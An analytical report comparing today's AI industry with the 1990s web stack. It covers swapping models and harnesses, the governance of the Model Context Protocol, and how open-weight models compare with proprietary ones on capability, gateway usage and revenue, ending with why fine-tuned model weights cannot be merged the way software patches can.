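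The model has no counterpart in the web stack because no document defines what it should return. SQL defines the answer to a query, so a programmer can check a new database against the old one. A model may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software problems. When they repeated a run with nothing changed, a median of 13 percent of tasks went from solved to unsolved or the reverse. When they replaced the model, the figure was 26 percent. A replacement model can therefore never be compatible in the way MariaDB was, and a customer can only measure how often it does the job.

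### Changing the model

A developer can often switch a program to a different model in a minute by changing the web address, the access key and the model's name. OpenAI's chat interface accepted a model's name, a list of messages labelled by who wrote them, and descriptions of any tools. Competitors copied this format so that OpenAI's customers could try their models without rewriting code. vLLM and Ollama, two free programs for running open-weight models, use the same format. Amazon likewise copied MongoDB's commands so that MongoDB's customers could switch without rewriting their code.

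No standards body owns the format, and it covers only what the providers have in common, but that is enough to let developers do a lot of switching between models and mixing of them. In a survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), half of the developers used both open and closed models.

OpenAI has since moved more of the work to its own servers, as *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (2025) explains. The paper comes from the Social Science Research Council, which hosts O'Reilly's AI Disclosures Project, so it shares his general outlook. Developers used to run the loop in steps 3 and 4 on their own machines and had to resend the entire conversation each time a tool was used. With the Responses API, which OpenAI released in March 2025, OpenAI's servers run the loop and can store the conversation, which saves time and bandwidth. But a developer who builds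 on it and then wants another company's model must also replace the software that manages the agent and the tools that came with it. Google followed with its Interactions API, and Anthropic can also run some tools on its own servers.

The instructions around a model may also work badly with its replacement. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a method that automatically builds a harness for software-security work and tunes it to one model. A harness tuned to Muse-Glimmer-30B cut the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2 percentage points. The same harness raised the success rate of a weaker model, Gemma-4-31B, by 24.5 points, because it contained general repair procedures that Gemma lacked. A harness tuned to Gemma raised Gemma's rate by 32.2 points.

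*MemoHarness* (2026) reports better transfer. The researchers tuned a harness with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and then used it with six other models. All six improved on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by about 10 points on average. Sound general advice seems to carry over between models, but instructions fitted to one model's behavior may not. The shop's programmers will probably need to retest their instructions after a switch, but they won't have to start from scratch. *Reinforcement Building* needed only a few hundred practice runs to tune a new harness.

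### Do models work better in their own maker's harness?

Anthropic makes the harness Claude Code for Claude, and OpenAI makes Codex for GPT. If each model did much better in its maker's harness, customers would in effect have to take the two together. Several experiments in 2026 changed only the harness.

| Model and tasks | Solved in its maker's harness | Solved in other harnesses | Experiment |
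|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 391 tasks | 95.1% | 93.1% and 93.4% | Liu and Han |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 45 hard tasks | 21 tasks | 19 to 23 tasks | Liu and Han |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 80 private tasks | 48.8% | 50.0% | Arjmandi |
| GPT-5.5, 80 private tasks | 55.6% | 54.4% | Arjmandi |

None of the four comparisons shows a clear advantage for the maker's harness. Claude Code's two-point lead with Opus 5.5 is not statistically significant, and it disappeared on the 45 hardest tasks. Claude Code solved 36 or 37 of those in each of three runs. Mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, solved 37, and the open-source OpenCode solved 38.

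*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used private tasks and recent contest problems because their answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The Claude average combines a 9-point deficit for Anthropic's harness on 61 tasks from companies' working code, the tasks most like the shop's bug, with a lead of almost 24 points on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this difference only after seeing the results, so another experiment should confirm it before anyone relies on it.

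Tests of longer work had similar results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models on AI research tasks and found the same ranking in Claude Code, in each model's own harness and in OpenCode. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol, on chains of programming requests in Codex, OpenHands and Pi. None of the twelve combinations, including GPT-5.6-sol in OpenAI's own Codex, beat mini-SWE-agent, and five did clearly worse.

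Results can still depend on the pairing of model and harness. With one of the Qwen models, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower than those of the other two harnesses, probably because it did not ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Good harness engineering also matters more when the model can take in little text at once. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) shortened old tool results as the conversation filled up and prompted the model when it stalled. Under a tight limit, this raised solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

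Harnesses differ more in cost than in success. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. Providers charge much less, however, for text they have recently processed. With Opus 5.5, an attempt at a hard task cost about the same in all three harnesses, at $0.42 in Claude Code and $0.39 in the other two. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

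A small harness can cost more to run than a larger one, because some models take more steps in a simple harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 used 65 times as many input tokens in one harness as in another and solved fewer tasks. Arjmandi estimated that the neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Claude and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. The Claude estimate is uncertain because usage records are missing, and the neutral harness could actually be cheaper with that model.

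O'Reilly wants the model kept separate from the harness, and for coding this already works. Six of the seven models that Liu and Han ran in Claude Code came from Anthropic's competitors, and Claude did as well in free harnesses as in Anthropic's. A lab may still win customers by making a more pleasant harness or by selling the harness and model together at a good price, but these experiments give customers little reason to think they must get both from the same lab.

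### Changing the harness from outside

Several harnesses are open source, so users can alter them as well as replace them. O'Reilly recommends Goose, which the payments company Block started, and Pi, which the programmer Mario Zechner designed for easy modification. The command to close Pi is "/quit", while in Claude Code and Codex it is "/exit". Many people have asked Zechner to add "/exit" or sent him the code for it, and he tells them to have Pi add it to their own copy. O'Reilly gives no usage figures for either harness. He mentions a catalogue of more than 24,600 open-source AI projects, but many of them may have few users.

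Users can also add to a harness without changing its code. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with small programs, for one kind of job. The shop could write one that explains how it calculates postage, and the harness would load it whenever a task involved shipping. AGENTS.md, a format OpenAI started, is a text file of project notes for any coding agent to read. Both are ordinary files, so a company can edit them and copy them to another harness. The transfer experiments suggest that a different model may follow them less well.

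Addy Osmani, who runs a conference with O'Reilly, thinks outsiders now take part in AI development by changing the harness, which includes skills and context files. "Almost nobody I work with is tinkering with weights," he told O'Reilly, but they constantly rewrite the harness. Similarly, fifteen people wrote most of Apache's core, while many others wrote modules.

### What moves into the weights

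O'Reilly takes Drew Breunig's observation seriously because only the lab can edit a proprietary model's weights. Breunig says a lab has to sell a product that gives ordinary people a decent answer to a lazy request, so it trains the model towards one dependable kind of answer. Someone who asks for a website without giving details tends to get the same typeface, colour gradients and boxes with a coloured border. Breunig calls this "trading diversity for reliability".

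His team avoided React, a popular toolkit for building web pages, on a recent project. He argued that every model is so proficient in React that using it would have produced the average of what everyone else was making. He has also started using GLM and Kimi, two families of Chinese open-weight models. He says they are easier to direct in a custom harness and that he didn't choose them to save money.

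Labs have good reasons to train behavior into a model's weights. Most customers are not programmers with a custom harness, and they benefit from a model that works without careful instructions. Safeguards trained into the weights are also harder to remove than those that exist only in the instructions, which a developer can delete.

Training can also tie a model to a harness. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on tasks in a harness called ZeroClaw. The model's score rose by 13.5 points in ZeroClaw but by only 3.3 and 4.6 points in two other harnesses. When it was trained in all three, its scores rose by 16.0, 9.5 and 20.3 points. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's records lost up to 29 points in another.

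A model maker can avoid most of this by training the model in many different harnesses. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its model, says that training in a single harness may tie the model's methods to that harness, so Xiaomi assembled many small ones from interchangeable parts. Xiaomi has reason to do this because other people choose or build the harnesses in which they run its model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell harnesses as well as models, so they have less reason to do this, but their models have done well in other companies' harnesses so far.

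These results do not settle Breunig's point, because the experiments measured whether a model fixed the bug, and he is concerned with whether a developer can make it do the work in an unusual way. A direct test would give successive versions of Claude or GPT the same odd but harmless instructions and count how often each version followed them. If later versions followed them less often, that would support both Breunig's point and O'Reilly's charge that the labs are repeating the mistake of Netscape and Microsoft. Without such a test, one skilled developer's experience is little more than a reason to investigate.

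### How MCP connects a tool

To read the customer's complaint, the shop's agent has to reach a ticketing system that another company makes. Before MCP, every AI application needed its own connector for every service, so ten applications and a hundred services could require a thousand connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each service needs only one, for a total of 110. Nick Cooper, an OpenAI engineer who helps run MCP, says in GitHub's account of the project that the AI platforms had each tried their own plugins and extensions, but these "just didn't get much traction".

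In MCP's terms, the host is the AI application, here the coding agent. A server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the host that handles the connection to one server. Looking up the complaint takes five steps:

1. The client asks the ticketing company's server which tools it offers. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary English and the inputs it needs.
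2. The harness adds the descriptions to the model's context.
3. The model's output names a tool and supplies the inputs. The client turns this into a message such as `{"method": "tools/call", "params": {"name": "get_ticket", "arguments": {"id": 4182}}}`.
4. The server checks that the programmer may see ticket 4182, fetches it and returns the text.
5. The harness adds the text to the conversation and sends it to the model.

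The ticketing company writes one server that works with Claude, ChatGPT and every other host. The shop can change its model or harness without losing the connection.

MCP has also become more like the web. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that it first connected an AI application to a server program on the same computer, over a connection that stayed open. This was awkward for large services, because either all of a user's requests had to reach the same machine or several machines had to share their records. The version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released on 28 July 2026 is stateless, like HTTP, so any available machine can answer any request.

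Use of MCP has grown very quickly. Programmers and their automated systems downloaded its development kits about 97 million times a month in December 2025 and close to half a billion times a month by July 2026. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, since one company's systems may download the same kit many times a day. Calls to tools are a better measure. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP calls in August were 98 times their January level. It doesn't give the January number, and one request can produce several calls. For example, asking ChatGPT to prepare for a meeting may produce separate calls to a calendar, Slack, an email account and Google Drive.

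### Who controls MCP?

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Block founded this body under the Linux Foundation, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 member organizations by 22 October 2026.

The transfer changed the legal position of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) more than its management. Under the project's rules, a Linux Foundation company sets trademark policy and must approve any change in governance, and the code and specification carry an open licence. Anthropic therefore can't put the next official version under a stricter licence, as the makers of MongoDB and Redis did with their databases.

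The Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement said that "little changes" on technical matters. The foundation's board handles money and membership, and the existing maintainers still decide what goes into the protocol. Two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. Both of them, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work at Anthropic. Soria Parra is an engineer who co-invented MCP, and the project announced Delimarsky's promotion in April (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

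MCP's rules reserve no seats for companies, and maintainers keep their positions if they change jobs. The Core Maintainers include engineers from OpenAI and Amazon, but Anthropic employs both Lead Maintainers, who make the final decisions. Power was more evenly spread in the Apache Group, where every member had a veto. MCP's other users are protected mainly by their ability to leave. If the Lead Maintainers favoured Claude too openly, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could copy the code and continue developing it under a new name.

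### Could a company add private features?

An AI company can add proprietary features to its MCP client, much as Netscape and Microsoft added theirs to HTML. OpenAI's Apps SDK, a kit for putting other companies' applications inside ChatGPT, works with ordinary MCP servers. But the Social Science Research Council found that the SDK also added requirements for the client, with little documentation, and that OpenAI did not intend other products to adopt them. A few days before it donated MCP, Anthropic added a feature to its own development kit, instead of to the protocol, that helps a model find the right tool. If enough services design their tools around features like these, the tools will work best in one company's assistant, and users will have a reason to choose that assistant.

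The companies have so far shared more of these additions than browser makers did in the 1990s. OpenAI and Anthropic worked with an open-source project to propose MCP Apps, a common version of the features for displaying applications, which is now an official extension. Amazon contributed another extension, for long-running jobs. These official extensions come close to the extension interface that O'Reilly admires in Apache. A company can still keep its best feature to itself, and may be more tempted to do so once it has a large lead in users.

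Hosted agents could weaken MCP without any change to the protocol. When OpenAI runs the agent on its own servers, its own search tools can run beside the model, but a request to an outside tool must leave OpenAI's network and return. Developers may choose OpenAI's tools because they respond faster. The Social Science Research Council suggests that providers let developers run their own MCP servers next to the hosted agent, which would remove most of the delay. *MCP in Practice* (Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) warns that protocols without safeguards "may simply relocate bottlenecks". It proposes requiring the operators of widely used servers to publish figures on usage and on how often they refuse access.

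### Who holds the context?

Moure and colleagues argue in *Protocols and Power* that competition shifts to context as models become cheap and alike. Each conversation, file and correction makes an application more useful to its user. Better results attract more people, who bring more data. Someone who leaves has to start again with a product that has none of their context. The paper compares a model without context to a borrowed phone, which works well but has none of the borrower's contacts or messages.

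MCP can loosen this hold only if the companies with the data cooperate. Salesforce limited what the workplace search company Glean could retrieve from Slack, which Salesforce owns, while launching a competing product. AI companies also withhold data. When the paper came out in August 2025, OpenAI gave developers no way to read what ChatGPT remembered about a user, even with the user's consent. AI companies can also withdraw access to their models. Anthropic temporarily cut off the coding application Windsurf's direct access to Claude when OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf.

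Moure and colleagues want the law to make large platforms and AI companies release a user's data to approved developers free of charge, including what an assistant has remembered or inferred. European banks already have to do this with account data. People could then store an assistant's memory of them with a service they choose, and any assistant they approved could read and update it. O'Reilly says that Letta and Nous Research, among others, are working on portable memory. Such a store could attract attackers, since people tell chatbots about their health and their marriages. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, has objected to data-sharing rules for banks partly because he thinks the intermediary companies create security risks.

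One of the paper's own examples makes context look like a weaker barrier to new competitors. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, went from nothing to more than $100 million in annual revenue in eighteen months, against established companies with far more user data. The paper offers this as proof that context is valuable, but Cursor's rise also suggests that a newcomer can gather the context it needs quickly, at least in programming, where the customer already holds most of it. Open access doesn't guarantee competition, and the paper concedes that Google came to dominate both browsers and email although both run on open protocols.

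The shop in the example could switch coding agents fairly easily, because its code, tests and tickets are in systems that any agent can read with permission. It might lose some notes that the old agent had stored in the vendor's account, such as that the tests fail unless a copy of the customer database is running, but a programmer could write most of them into AGENTS.md in an afternoon. Switching would be harder for someone who has talked to a personal assistant about work, family and health for two years. Much of the assistant's usefulness comes from a profile it has inferred, which the user has never seen and couldn't write down for its replacement.

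## Are open-weight models taking business from the proprietary labs?

In 2026, open-weight models took a large share of use where it is measured, but a much smaller share of the money. Customers can change models with little effort, so an open-weight model that does the same work for less ought to take business from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs with the best-documented sales, were still taking in tens of billions of dollars a year.

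### How far behind are the open models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and proprietary models in months, counting from when a proprietary model first reached a given score on a set of tests to when an open model matched it. The online chart *How far behind is open-source AI?* does this with scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026 and the best open model at the time, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier.

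The gap was widest in December 2024, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 matched Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It has since been as small as 2.2 months. Only 23 of the 324 open models in the chart beat every open model before them. Four Chinese companies narrowed the gap recently: DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax.

The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into its own index, found that the best open models had been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind since January 2026. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Scores for single models are uncertain (Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159), so the average is more reliable than any single comparison. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four in May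 2026, so the gap was not shrinking over that period.

Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time skilled people take to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's fit to the data puts open models 4.4 months behind proprietary ones. Proprietary models' task length had been doubling every 5.5 months, so the best of them could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as the best open model could. Open models' task length had been doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but this projection relies heavily on what Mozilla itself calls a simplified calculation.

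The gap is often wider on specialised tests. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open model at cybersecurity, matched the scores proprietary models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the gap was about seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute tested older models on cybersecurity and reported a gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

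Another comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 tests, some with public questions and some with private ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. General indexes that rely on public tests may therefore understate the gap for customers with unusual work.

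A model half a year behind the leading ones can still do a lot. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 per attack, before users had received the update.

### Where do the proprietary models still lead?

In early September 2026, the top four models on Artificial Analysis's index were proprietary and the next four were open. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3, then the best open model, scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and cost 30 percent as much. Anthropic has released newer models since.

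| Kind of work | Best open result | Proprietary result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in a command-line terminal | Kimi K3, 88.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8 |
| Real software-engineering tickets | Kimi K3, 81.2 | Claude Fable 5, 86.6 |
| Finding several facts in a million tokens of text | DeepSeek V4-Pro, 41% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89% |
| Professional knowledge work, graded by experts | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5, ahead by 92 Elo points |

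In Elo, the rating system that chess players use, a 92-point lead means that graders would prefer Fable 5's work to Kimi K3's about 63 percent of the time. That is a clear advantage, but Kimi K3 would still win more than a third of the comparisons. When Kimi K3 came out, it was ahead of every proprietary model at building the visible parts of websites. The models' makers ran most of these tests themselves, so small differences don't mean much.

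The widest gap in the table is in the million-token result, which matters to anyone who wants to give a model a whole archive or a large program at once. Proprietary services also come with security certifications and promises not to keep customers' data. A hospital or bank that runs an open model itself has to arrange those separately.

### Who is doing the counting?

Much of the evidence on use comes from gateways such as OpenRouter, which let developers reach many companies' models through one connection. In OpenRouter's rankings for August 2026, which Mozilla reproduces, eight of the top ten models by tokens were open, and seven of those were Chinese. DeepSeek also overtook Google that month in the number of requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks. But OpenRouter attracts customers who want an easy way to switch between models, and its rankings leave out use by companies that contract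 directly with a lab such as Anthropic or run a model such as Kimi on their own machines.

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for developers, publishes a monthly index of traffic through its own gateway. The sample has the same gaps, and Vercel has an interest in showing that customers benefit from a choice of many models. The index is more useful than OpenRouter's ranking because it also shows what the traffic costs. The June row below comes from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and the July row from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports the August figures from the next edition.

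| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Average price of a proprietary token, compared with an open one |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | under 4% | more than 9.8 times |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 times |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. If the gateway's customers had used 100 million tokens in August and spent $100, open models would have processed 56 million tokens for $14, or 25 cents per million. Proprietary models would have processed the other 44 million for $86, or $1.95 per million. The second price is 7.8 times the first, which is the figure Vaughan-Nichols calculated. This price difference is why open models can have most of the use but only about a seventh of the revenue.

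The 7.8 ratio compares average prices across all use of open and proprietary models, so it isn't a discount that any particular customer could get. Much of the open traffic went to the cheapest models. In July, DeepSeek V4 Flash processed nearly a fifth of all tokens on the gateway at a sixteenth of the average price. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, so prices varied more among open models than between the open and proprietary averages. As use of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 grew rapidly in July, the ratio fell to 6.0. Proprietary labs also sell cheap models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, which cost a sixth of the gateway's average.

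Vercel values every request at the lab's published list price, so the figures ignore any discounts that large customers negotiate. It also counts traffic as open only when one of the four Chinese companies named above serves its own model. That leaves out Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and the open models from Google and OpenAI, so the open share of its traffic was probably higher than reported. Databricks, a data company that publishes a similar index from thousands of businesses, includes all of these models, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Vercel's.

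By October the open share of tokens had passed 70 percent, according to heise online (2026). It had been about 7 percent the previous December. A rise that fast probably reflects a few very busy applications more than a general shift among companies. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers was running an open model in production in June. Counting tokens gives the heaviest users the most weight, much as counting site names favoured whatever software the big hosting companies ran.

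In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79 percent said they used open models and 71 percent said they used proprietary ones. But the developers' open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than their proprietary ones. Larger companies got more of their proprietary models into production than small companies did, while company size made little difference for open models. Mozilla attributes the gap to a lack of tools for running open models, because 27 percent of developers named computing costs as an obstacle and only 17 percent complained that the models weren't good enough. Mozilla has campaigned for open software since it inherited Netscape's code, but the lower production rate for open models doesn't help its case.

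The survey and the gateway figures are more consistent than they first appear. A developer who uses DeepSeek through a gateway doesn't have to run it, so gateway traffic reflects how much developers use open-weight models when someone else runs them.

### Are the labs losing sales?

Proprietary labs can lose share of a fast-growing market and still increase their sales. Total spending on Vercel's gateway rose 37 percent in July. For every $100 customers spent in June, less than $4 went to open models. For every $100 they spent in June, they spent $137 in July, about $12 of it on open models. Spending on proprietary models therefore rose from just under $100 to about $125, an increase of at least a quarter.

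In August, however, spending on proprietary models may have fallen. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that the average price per token fell by 23.2 percent. Proprietary models' share of spending also fell, from 91.4 to 86 percent. With both changes, spending on proprietary models fell unless customers used at least 38 percent more tokens than in July. Token use had grown by 29 percent in June and 59 percent in July, so spending could have risen or fallen.

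The losses on the gateway were also very uneven. Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40 percent in April to 11 percent in July, and most of the share it lost in July went to DeepSeek. The drop was mainly in personal assistants and other consumer products, where Google's cheap models had been popular. Vercel also attributes most of the fall in the big labs' share of spending to Google. These losses are surprising if Google holds the position Microsoft held in the browser wars, as some people argue, but traffic from Google's search page and phones doesn't go through Vercel.

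Anthropic was hardly affected. In July it received 65 percent of customers' spending on the gateway while handling 30 percent of the tokens, and it received more than 80 percent of spending on coding agents. Its tokens cost on average 4.4 times as much as other providers', up from 3.4 times in June, partly because customers were buying the new and expensive Fable 5. Customers could switch to a cheaper model by changing one line of code, and many did for simpler work. Vercel concludes that price competition is happening "in the part of the market with the least money in it".

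Anthropic's sales show much the same pattern. The industry analyst's newsletter *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) reports that the company's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45 percent from $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue had grown by about 147 percent in the second quarter. In dollars, the increase fell from about $6.9 billion to $5.2 billion. Open models may explain part of the slowdown, but few companies sustain growth of 147 percent a quarter for long.

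OpenAI's sales are less certain. Parekh put its annualized revenue at about $70 billion, the widely cited figure, but Patience reported in October that it was actually closer to $50 billion. Annualized revenue is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, and the labs count those sales differently. Neither figure measures how many customers left for an open model.

Patience argues that open models also limit what the labs can charge customers who don't switch, because every buyer can mention an alternative when negotiating. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, found that the average price its American customers paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents by September, according to Fortune (2026). Frontier models, the most capable and expensive ones, dropped from about 53 percent of use to 45 percent in roughly a month. The top 1 percent of customers by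 spending, who provide about 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August.

Ramp's figures can't show how much of this is due to open models, since a company that moves from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5-Nano also pays less but stays with OpenAI. GPT-5-Nano accounted for 85 percent of OpenAI's token growth on Vercel's gateway in July. Cheap proprietary models might cost more or not exist without open ones, but nobody has measured that effect.

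Open models can get more expensive too. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August. Its licence lets anyone else run its models, so rival hosts can limit its price rises by undercutting it. Some newer licences place more restrictions on hosts. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open among the models whose licences require inference services above a $20 million threshold to sign a separate agreement. MongoDB changed its licence for much the same reason.

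### Good enough for what?

Ben Lorica (2026), who writes the newsletter Gradient Flow, argues in *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win* that open models don't have to be the best to win. He watched Linux displace Sun's Solaris operating system during the dot-com years and expects something similar in AI. He thinks a four-month lead matters less once a cheaper model can do the job. He cites a comparison in which an open model did nearly as well as two of Anthropic's at about a fifth of the cost per completed task. Cost per task is a better guide than cost per token, because a model with cheap tokens may save nothing if it needs several attempts.

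Companies that build AI products make the same case more bluntly. Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything makes app-building software, told Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, that "most agent work isn't hard" and likened companies' choice of models to chartering a jet to cross the street. Dheeraj Pandey, the head of the business-software company DevRev, said that open models were almost as accurate as frontier ones on his company's test of office tasks. Both men sell products that become more profitable as models get cheaper, but they also pay for the models and would lose customers if they chose badly.

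A web server could be good enough in a way that a model can't, because HTTP defined what a correct reply looked like, even as sites added scripts, encryption and virtual domains in the 1990s. Once Apache sent correct replies quickly and without crashing, a more expensive server such as Netscape's had little to offer that a visitor would notice.

No such limit has appeared for models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that compared open and proprietary models over several years, had to use different tests for different eras. Its first era includes the summer of 2023, when Meta's Llama 2 became the first open model to approach the frontier on the benchmarks of the time. Anyone who called open models good enough on that evidence would have been judging them as chatbots, but three years later coding agents were the largest use of tokens on Vercel's gateway.

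Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes the result as a permanent chase. He writes there that open models bring enormous savings once they can do a task, but the best proprietary models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks". Suppose a law firm pays a lab $10 for each contract that its newest model reviews, because no other model is reliable enough. Four months later an open model can do the work for $2, and the lab has to cut its price or lose the business. If the lab by then has a model that can also draft the contracts, the firm may pay $10 for that. The lab can stay in business as long as each new model opens up work worth about as much as the work it just lost. If one release fails to do that, open models will catch up with nearly everything the lab sells.

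Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta count the faster pace of AI among the main differences from the 1990s. This pace helps open models because a lab's lead over any one of them is short, but it also hurts them because they are soon out of date. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports a half-life of six weeks for AI models on Vercel's gateway. If a model loses half of its traffic every six weeks, it has only about a seventh left after four months. By the time an open model matches the best proprietary model of a few months earlier, most of the proprietary model's users have already moved to other models.

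Teams that switch models don't all move to better ones, though. Between June and July, three in five of the busier teams on Vercel's AI Gateway changed at least a quarter of their mix of models, and Vercel found that the whole fall in the average price came from those choices. A quarter of teams cut their cost per token by more than 30 percent, and another quarter paid at least 20 percent more. Vercel's first *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume workloads used more than 30 different models on average. Companies seem to be sending easy work to cheap models and paying for the best ones where mistakes are expensive. Gillin came to the same conclusion after talking to businesses and didn't find them abandoning frontier models.

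Lorica concedes that he could be wrong, and that open models could instead become like Android, with most of the use, and proprietary models like iOS, with most of the profit. The August figures from Vercel's gateway look much more like this than like what happened with Linux and Solaris. Once cheap PCs running Linux could do what Sun's computers did, Sun had no higher-paying customers to turn to, whereas Anthropic does, at least for now. Web servers had a milder version of this split in 2001, when Apache ran most websites but Microsoft's server ran about half of those that handled encrypted transactions.

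The comparison with iOS, however, assumes that the labs will keep a good part of their revenue as profit. Anthropic told investors that its adjusted operating margin was 11 percent in the third quarter, which is thin for a company charging 4.4 times what its competitors do. It is also debatable what an "adjusted" margin should exclude.

Lambert expects the split to continue. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, such as routine background work in a business. He thinks the proprietary labs could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. A lab that releases its weights would have less of this feedback because it doesn't see most of what people do with them.

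Progress at the frontier could also stall, as it did in browsers when Microsoft stopped improving Internet Explorer and gave Firefox time to overtake it. Microsoft could stop because it had no serious competitor left, whereas the AI labs compete with each other and their customers switch quickly. Export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks in June. After it came back on 1 July, its traffic on Vercel's gateway soon returned to the old level, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month had never used it before.

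## Can AI models be built, run and maintained the way Apache was?

An open-weight model is cheap to use partly because someone else has already paid to train it. Nobody paid for Apache's development in this way. Its developers worked on it in their spare time, and each fix was useful to the person who wrote it even if nobody else contributed. People build much of the software around AI models this way, but not the leading models. A single organisation trains each of those, decides what to release and can stop whenever it likes.

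### Two good changes can make a bad model

Any webmaster could read an Apache patch, apply it and see whether the server still worked. Patches from different people were usually compatible, because a change to the logging code, for instance, seldom affected the password check.

A model's weights are harder to split into independent parts. For example, a model might have only three weights, a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, and answer a medical question with a × b and a legal question with a × c. Its answers are 2 and 3, but the right answers are 4 and 6. One team fixes the medical answer by raising a to 2. A second team, starting from the same original, fixes the legal answer by raising c to 6. Each version passes its team's test, but a model with both changes answers the legal question with 2 × 6 = 12, twice the right answer.

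The teams changed different numbers, so a program that compares files would find no conflict. Two Apache patches could also clash like this, but a programmer could read both and see why. Nobody can read a change to a large model that way. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new material, can slightly shift a great many parameters.

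Researchers can sometimes combine fine-tuned models. *Model Soups* (Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) showed that averaging the weights of several versions of an image-recognition model often gave a better model than the best single version. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones and added the difference to another copy, much as a programmer applies a patch. Several such additions interfere with one another. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav and colleagues, 2023) reduced the interference by dropping the smallest changes and, where the remaining changes would move a weight in opposite directions, keeping only those in the direction with the larger total.

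These methods generally need versions that descend from the same original. Two models trained from scratch have no matching parts, so nobody can average Kimi with GLM.

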